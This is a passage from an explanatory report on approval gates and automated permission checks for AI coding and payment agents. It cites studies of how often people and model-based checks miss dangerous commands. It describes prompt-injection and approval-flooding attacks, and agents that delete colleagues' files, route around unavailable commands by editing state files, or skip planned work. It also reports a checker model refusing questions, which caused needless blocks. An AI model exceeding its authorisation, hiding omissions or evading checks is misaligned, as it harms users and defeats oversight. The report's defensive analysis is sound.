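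The effect of a standing permission also depends on how carefully the user grants it. In one simulated test, the agent tried to switch from an approved recipient to a new one. When every action needed its own approval, an approver who read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient let the switch through 20% of the time. This never happened when a standing permission kept the recipient fixed. For an approver who approved 30% of cards without reading them, the standing permission raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one unread approval also covered later actions.

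Limits on each action can fail if the agent splits a large action into small ones. In the tests, split payments always got past the gateway when it checked each part separately, and never did when it also limited the total. Agent Step-Up's default settings require a fresh approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, whatever standing permissions the user has granted.

The Agent Payments Protocol uses a form of standing permission when the user isn't present. The user signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment provider then check the purchase against the constraints. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. It also forbids the agent from reusing a permission unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent might ignore that rule, so the merchant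 and the payment provider should keep their own count of how many times each permission is used.

An agent that runs on a schedule may have nobody to ask when it reaches a gate. The UT Austin slides advise developers never to treat an approver's absence as permission. The agent has to wait, or work within a standing permission granted earlier.

### What a second device adds

Kodathala and colleagues found that the phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but they never tampered with that computer's display. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions. The two designs also gave the same results in all the tests based on AgentDojo.

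Besides any protection against malware, the phone's passkey can give people outside the company evidence of the approval. Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, which sets secure-login standards, says banks and regulators need to know what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it, even when the user consented well before the purchase. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft IETF proposal, defines a signed approval record that outsiders can check without relying on the company or the agent's software.

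Such a signature proves that the user's phone approved a particular action. It can't prove that the user read the card.

### Floods of requests

An agent that can't forge an approval can keep asking until the user gives one. People who steal passwords use the same trick, sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" by mistake or to make the requests stop. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven runtimes for this, and none limited the number of requests within a run. In five of them, a single reply from the model created 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's design let the researchers open 50 because it leaves such limits to the surrounding application.

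Binding doesn't help here, because each request can be for exactly the action the attacker wants. If an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one mistake in k requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An approver who makes this mistake 20% of the time has a 49% chance of making it at least once over three requests, and a 99% chance over 20. These figures assume independent decisions, which real ones aren't, and a tired user may get worse as the requests continue.

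Agent Step-Up allows one pending approval card per session and three per user. It merges identical requests, limits each session to six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against a simulated approver who read the cards but sometimes missed details, flooding succeeded every time without these limits and still succeeded 45–60% of the time with them.

Stricter limits would help, but they would also affect honest agents. A lockout after one refusal would prevent an agent from correcting a harmless mistake, such as a wrong attachment, and wouldn't protect a user who approves the first request. Reducing the approver's error rate from 20% to 2% would lower the chance of at least one mistake in three requests from 49% to about 6%.

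## Do people catch dangerous actions, and does an automated check do better?

Most real approvers probably accept more than 20% of bad requests. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, let through 11% of the same commands.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so their own code was never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

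The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Of the 1,053 commands, auto mode blocked 800 that the tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers blocked 143 in total, so auto mode and the tester both blocked 137 (143 − 6) and both allowed the remaining 110 (1,053 − 800 − 6 − 137).

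| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, which the testers rarely did. They blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. That gap is probably too large to be chance, unless the study used only a few different commands. An attentive person who caught half of the 116 would raise the combined block rate to about 94%.

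These numbers warrant caution for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had little to lose, and someone who knows an environment is disposable might approve a deletion there that they would refuse at work. The prompts were all shell commands, so the result may not apply to an email with two recipients or a payment to a new account. The commands may also have resembled those described in auto mode's rules, which would favour auto mode.

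Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't.

Still, only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. Tiredness during the session can't be the main explanation either, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

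The rarity of dangerous commands may matter more. People did much better in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, where half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary ones, which is closer to what a real user faces.

### How users answer real prompts

Claude Code's 97% approval rate is up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. The rate alone shows little about how well people catch dangerous actions, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were safe. It is more concerning given the tester study, in which people approved dangerous commands nearly as readily.

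Users treat plans differently. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Most of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different approach. But they suggest that people read a question about their own goals, at least when it comes once per task instead of dozens of times.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The share with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started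 with prompts turned off.

Without an automated check, those sessions would realistically have no approver at all. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on, so commands they would have allowed go to the check instead. The permissions return when the user switches to another mode.

### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and security researchers worried about it long before AI agents existed.

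The classic field study of browser warnings is Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which used Firefox and Chrome data on more than 25 million warnings shown in ordinary use. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. For Chrome's, the figure was 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought that users might be ignoring valid warnings, or that invalid warnings in Chrome might be annoying them and wearing them out.

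These figures are old, and browsers have changed their warnings since, but the figures still show how much the response can vary. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, and CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised designers to limit how many warnings people see.

Agent approvals seem very likely to produce habituation. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds in a day, nearly all for harmless commands, so clicking yes without reading is faster and almost always right. The user may not find out about the occasional mistake until long after the click, if at all.

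The EU's AI Act addresses a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the Act's consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of this tendency, override the system's output and stop the system safely.

The article doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

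Making people aware of automation bias may not help much. The 2025 journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's results support this, since a warning about over-reliance would not reduce the number of prompts.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, allow it or force a prompt. It then allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to the automated check. The check is a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

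This model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision, much as a trusted card doesn't rely on the agent's description. It removes the results because injected instructions usually arrive in them.

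Anthropic also tried giving the check other combinations of inputs. Including the explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. First, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic's March 2026 figures, from an earlier version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, show the benefits and drawbacks of the second stage.

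| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Exfiltration attempts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks, but it lets through more dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

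Anthropic's configuration guide describes two kinds of block rule. A soft rule covers destructive actions such as releasing code to a live service. The user can clear it by describing the exact action, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. A hard rule applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers exfiltration. Even a user who wants to send secrets to an outside server has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

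"Never" is a design goal here, though, because the rules are ordinary sentences that a model interprets. The model can fail to recognise exfiltration, as it did in 5.7% of the synthetic cases in March. Auto mode also allows read-only web requests by default, so an agent could probably leak data through its choice of which ordinary addresses to request. A limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", isn't firm either. The check respects it, but the limit can disappear when the harness condenses the conversation to save room. For a firm limit, the user needs a deny rule, which the harness applies before the check runs.

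After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Approving the action at that prompt resumes auto mode. If the check returns no verdict, Claude Code fails safe and refuses the action. An unattended run generally has nobody to ask, so the action doesn't go ahead and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

Users can also require human approval for particular commands while leaving auto mode on for everything else. These rules match the text of a command, so the same action written differently can avoid the prompt, although it still goes through the automated check.

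### Real sessions and simulated attacks

To measure harm in ordinary use rather than responses to planted commands, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

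The comparison has the advantage of real users on real projects, but those users chose their own mode. A developer about to touch a live database might switch to manual approval because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall without any harm being prevented. The result fits the tester study but would be weak evidence on its own.

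In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the attacks that got past the check to strengthen it, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

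The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Anthropic had seen and those it hadn't. The result on unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to them. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

In Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar check called Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

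These tests are better evidence about the models than about Anthropic's check. Attacks on the Claude models hardly ever succeeded even without a gate, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had much more to catch, and it cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42.

A score of zero is also compatible with a true success rate above zero. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and repeats of one scenario aren't independent. Counting each scenario once, the success rate on new scenarios could be as high as about 4%.

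### When the request is ambiguous

The tests so far mostly used actions that were plainly wrong. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the limits weren't. The requests covered four kinds of operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and deleting code branches. The researchers ran them in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in spring 2026, as Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains, so they tested an early version of auto mode.

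The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the problem was a lack of complete mediation, because 36.8% of all the actions never reached the check. These were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state.

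Even among the 160 actions the check evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose a different kind of task.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese coding agent Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Of the unauthorised actions that reached each product's check, Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%).

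None of the three reliably distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Claude Code's check, for example, blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues looked at why and found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the check approves.

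The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the project the task covered. They then reran the same checks on the same actions.

| | Unauthorised actions missed: original request | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
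| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here but was 54% in the first run on the same 24 actions. The check doesn't always give the same answer twice, so these percentages are rough, but the improvement is much larger than that variation.

The benchmark marks the checks down for breaking rules nobody gave them. It's fair to object to this, but most people would expect an assistant to leave a colleague's files alone without being told, and an approver who isn't sure can refuse or ask.

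Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's check missed 82 of the 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

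Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the team reran all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with unauthorised changes. The added sentences were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users would leave some limits out, and the study doesn't show how well a partial statement works.

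Even when the limits are clear, an automated check can miss a violation if it doesn't know what the action will affect. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier query. Stating the limits made little difference to how many unauthorised job cancellations the researchers' own check missed, which was still 60%. Adding the query results cut the share missed to 4%.

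This is awkward for Anthropic, which hides those results from its check to keep injected instructions out. The harness could look up a few specific facts itself and pass only those to the check. Claude Code already does something like this. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it looks up whether there are any uncommitted changes and passes the answer to the check. It could look up a job's owner in the same way.

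Codex's check had a different weakness. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, usually because they seemed small or reversible. The harm may not be small for other people, such as a colleague whose files are deleted.

### Can the check replace the person?

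The day after Anthropic announced the change of default, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

Willison describes an attack that the automated check might miss. An outside software package comes with routine-looking instructions that tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and the second package steals data when it runs. Running it would look like an ordinary setup step. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this and still recommends limiting what agents can reach.

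This is a reason not to rely on any approver, human or automated, when the harm depends on something the approver can't see. A person would probably approve the same setup step, so it doesn't justify bringing back the prompts.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) made a stronger case for human approval three months earlier, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that an approver has to judge whether an action matches what the user wants, and that only the user really knows. Requests are imprecise, and a better model can't recover the missing information that exists only in the user's head. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that guards it. A rule the user writes, such as one limiting the agent to a single folder, leaves much less to interpret.

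They also point out that of 21 agent products they reviewed as of April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent ran, and none relied on a model to check whether actions matched the user's intent. The claim that none did was already doubtful, because Claude Code's auto mode had roughly this kind of check by then. It is even weaker evidence now that auto mode is the default.

The argument about missing information is much better supported. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the unauthorised actions broke rules the user hadn't stated, and that stronger models were no better at guessing those rules. The argument about attacks on the guard also has some merit, although hiding tool results from the guard makes it considerably harder to attack.

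Wang and colleagues criticize current approval prompts. They describe users as "OK-button machines" and complain that standing permissions tend only to grow, with just two of the 21 products offering any way to narrow them. They propose asking fewer, better questions. As a precedent, they cite browser warnings, whose designers responded to poor results by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic. They would also have a model look for ambiguities before the task begins, when the user is already thinking about what they want.

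Users' knowledge of what they meant doesn't help if they don't read the approval prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't read it closely enough. So it seems best to have users state a limit or correct the plan before the agent starts, and let the automated check apply this to each command. In the file-deletion task, writing "only my own files" once probably helps more than answering fifty prompts.

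Some actions still justify human review, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems. An ordinary prompt in the middle of a long session is a poor way to do this, since people shown such prompts caught about one dangerous command in twenty. The review needs to be rare enough to stand out, and the reviewer needs a trusted card and enough time to read it.

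## At which steps of a long task should the agent stop and ask?

If people will read only a few approval cards properly, the harness has to choose where in a long task to put them. Frequent checks catch errors early but take up the user's time. A single check at the end avoids interruptions, but one early mistake can spoil all the later work. When the agent can fix a mistake by redoing the work, the choice is mostly about time and can be calculated fairly simply, but leaks and payments need a different rule.

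### How people check an agent's work

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same pattern:

1. **Confirmation:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
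3. **Correction:** they told the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redoing:** the agent repeated the work from the faulty step onwards.

All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. In five trials, the participant missed an error. The agent's log could also be misleading. In one case, it listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

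### The model

The model selects checkpoints to minimise the user's expected time. Its inputs are the probability pₘ that the agent gets each step m right, assuming the earlier steps were right, and the time it takes to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

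T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error from i+1 to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. V(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if all later checks are in the best places, and it is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. The chance that the first error is at m is pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ).

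If there is no error, the user confirms once and the agent moves on. If there is an error, the user also has to find and correct it, and the agent returns to the last good step and redoes everything from step m to step j.

The program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and finds the best place for the next check from each earlier step. In one five-step example, the agent's success rates are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best places for the remaining checks are after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the unreliable step 2 gets its own check and steps 4 and 5 share one.

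### A six-step example

Take a task with six steps and a 10% chance of error at each, including when the agent redoes it. On average, each step then fails 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 times before it succeeds. With one check at the end, an error at step 1 means redoing six steps, an error at step 2 means redoing five, and so on:

(6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 1/9 ≈ 2.3 steps redone

With another check after step 3, no error costs more than three steps:

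(3 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 1/9 ≈ 1.3 steps redone

The middle check therefore saves one step of repeated work on average but adds one more confirmation. Whether this saves time overall depends on how long a step takes. The table uses assumed times of 10 seconds per confirmation and 3 seconds for each step the user inspects during diagnosis, both taken from a simulation by Zhou and colleagues. It leaves out the agent's first run and the time to write corrections, which are the same for every schedule.

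| Checks | Steps redone | Confirmations | Added time, 10-second steps | Added time, 60-second steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 2.3 | 1.7 | 46 seconds | 163 seconds |
| After step 3 and at the end | 1.3 | 2.7 | 44 seconds | 110 seconds |
| After every step | 0.7 | 6.7 | 75 seconds | 109 seconds |

The confirmation counts aren't whole numbers because the user has to confirm again after a correction. The middle check saves almost a minute when steps are slow but makes little difference when they are quick. Checking every step wastes time when steps are quick.

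The agent's reliability matters even more. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only the final check when it got 99% right. As agents improve, saving time becomes a weaker reason to interrupt them.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. All 48 participants supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, using both schedules for each type of task. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model's schedule was based on the assumption that the agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right.

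Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most of the benefit came in tasks with early errors, which finished about 29% faster. Tasks with errors in the middle finished about 2% faster, and tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer because of the extra checks. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because the user had fewer steps to review.

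The saving is probably less than 13.54% in ordinary use, because the trials in this comparison all seem to have contained a planted error. Based on the model's own accuracy figures, about a third of ordinary runs would contain no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

### Steps the agent can't redo

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that the user finds the error, and that the agent can go back and redo the work. But no one can undo a leak, and a payment to a stranger may be just as final.

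Suppose step 5 of the six-step task is a payment. Checking after step 3 and at the end is efficient, but the user wouldn't see the payment until the money had gone. Entering a very long redo time for step 5 wouldn't solve this, because the model places checks only after finished steps. The gate has to come after the agent has fixed the amount and payee but before the payment's commit point, even if another schedule would save time.

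Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A sensible way to combine the two would be to put a gate before each irreversible step, then use their model to decide whether the steps in between also need checks.

### Approving a plan, a step or the combined result

Early and late checks differ both in time and in what the user sees. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: restricting the agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step.

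An approval can come at three points:

| What the user approves | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a false assumption, a step that shouldn't happen at all | Details that nobody knows yet, and later departures from the plan |
| Each step, just before it runs | A wrong recipient, amount, file or command | Harm from several steps that each look ordinary |
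| The combined result, before it becomes final (a commit) | Effects that build up, such as private data in a summary or a mass deletion | Anything that left earlier, and details buried in a long review |

Plans seem to get more attention than single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later.

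Agents also don't always do what the plan says. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each review plans for two software features, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, which lets users comment on individual assumptions and add tests. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. They followed 42 of the 51 specific commitments that the developers had added. This included 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones, although the two sets of commitments weren't alike. Review and revision took 18 minutes on average in Waypoint and 8 in the ordinary mode.

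All 32 results passed the study's tests for the requested features. In one, the agent stopped after the server work without making the planned web and mobile changes. A user who approved that plan and then checked only the test results would have missed the omission.

Step approval can miss harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoice rows sent to the auditor. In another example, from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent summarises logs that contain a secret key and then prepares a message to its team that may carry information derived from the key.

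Someone reviewing the combined result can find that connection, but may miss it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for reviewing an agent's steps made people more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate.

### When a plan goes out of date

A user approves a plan before the agent has read the material it will work from. In the price-list task, the plan might be to read the list, fetch the supplier's page, compare prices, and draft and send a reply. Suppose the page contains hidden instructions to quote the company's maximum price. An agent that follows them still takes only the steps in the plan, but the user never agreed to reveal that price.

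This can happen without an attacker. The page may say that the supplier has discontinued a product, and the agent may reasonably ask about a more expensive substitute. The plan's wording covers the new email because it described the contents vaguely, and the agent couldn't have been more specific before seeing the page.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the agent asks the user for approval whenever it needs a new plan. However, the agent itself judges whether it needs one, so a hijacked agent could continue under the old plan. It seems safer for the harness to enforce whatever the user could settle in advance, such as the recipient's address, and to ask the user again about content the agent wrote after reading the page.

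Facts can also change while the agent works, and how the harness rechecks them before acting affects how often it has to ask again. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and ready for release. Its version number then changes, either because of a routine audit update or because a new validation failed. A check that only compares version numbers would stop the release in both cases. A check of whether the snapshot is still valid would stop it only after the failed validation, so the user wouldn't have to approve the release again after a routine update.

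### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

Placing gates automatically requires identifying which actions the harness can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Reading a local file | Run freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Run, then notify |
| Compensable at a known cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
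| Hard to recover | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending private text to an outsider | Never act without approval |

They count an action as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing a post and later deleting it meets at most the first two conditions, because people may have read the post and remember it.

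A reversible action can still cause harm. An agent can restart a service it has shut down, but customers can't use the service in the meantime. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. In its design, the harness first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Categories that are too coarse hold up safe actions, while those that are too fine are a burden to keep up to date.

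The agent should run harmless reads without asking, notify the user after small reversible changes, and wait for approval before doing anything irreversible or high-impact. AWS suggests a similar baseline in which read-only operations run freely, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval.

Letting an agent read without approval can leak data, because fetching a web page also sends data out. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions different policies would have stopped. A simple split between reads and writes caught 18 of 29 attack actions. A policy that also treated web requests as possible leaks caught all 29 and added only nine approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The 29 actions were a selected subset from one older model, but all 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks.

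Software can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed action and scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step reduces the score to zero. Any external side effect also reduces it to zero. The system refuses actions that score below 0.8.

Many tasks exist to produce an irreversible effect, so an agent that refuses irreversible actions can fail them. Across 18 combinations of model and customer-service domain, the refusals raised the average task score in eight. In the airline domain, the score of the agent with the best baseline fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Asking the user would probably lower scores less, but the study has no verified comparison for its version that asks. That version also accepts any recent word of agreement from the user, so an approval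 isn't tied to a particular action.

### Staging and undo

Staging lets an agent finish most of its work before anything becomes final. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preference for drafts, dry runs and staged execution. *Cordon* applies this to a whole task:

1. The agent changes temporary copies of files, and reads those copies when it needs them again.
2. Outgoing messages wait in an outbox.
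3. The software checks the changes, the messages and the data behind them together, and asks for approval where its policy requires it.
4. If the check passes, the software applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards the copies and cancels the messages.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows. An ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all 45, adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and *Cordon* stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the kinds of harm that *Cordon* checks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would stop other kinds.

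An outbox works well for the supplier email, which can wait until everything else is ready. It can't hold a fetch whose result the agent needs for its next step, so fetches still need their own control.

Undoing an agent's edit by restoring an old version can erase newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. Merging the versions kept it, but when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and someone else had to resolve the conflict.

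A rollback should usually include the agent's prompt as well. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, even when it can only partly reverse changes in the outside world. If the harness restores the files but leaves a malicious page in the prompt, the agent may try the same action again.

### Actions that are hard to classify

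A small edit can trigger a message, as with the calendar invitation that carried meeting details outside a company. Changing the status of a support ticket may make the ticket system email the customer, and changing the status back doesn't recall the email.

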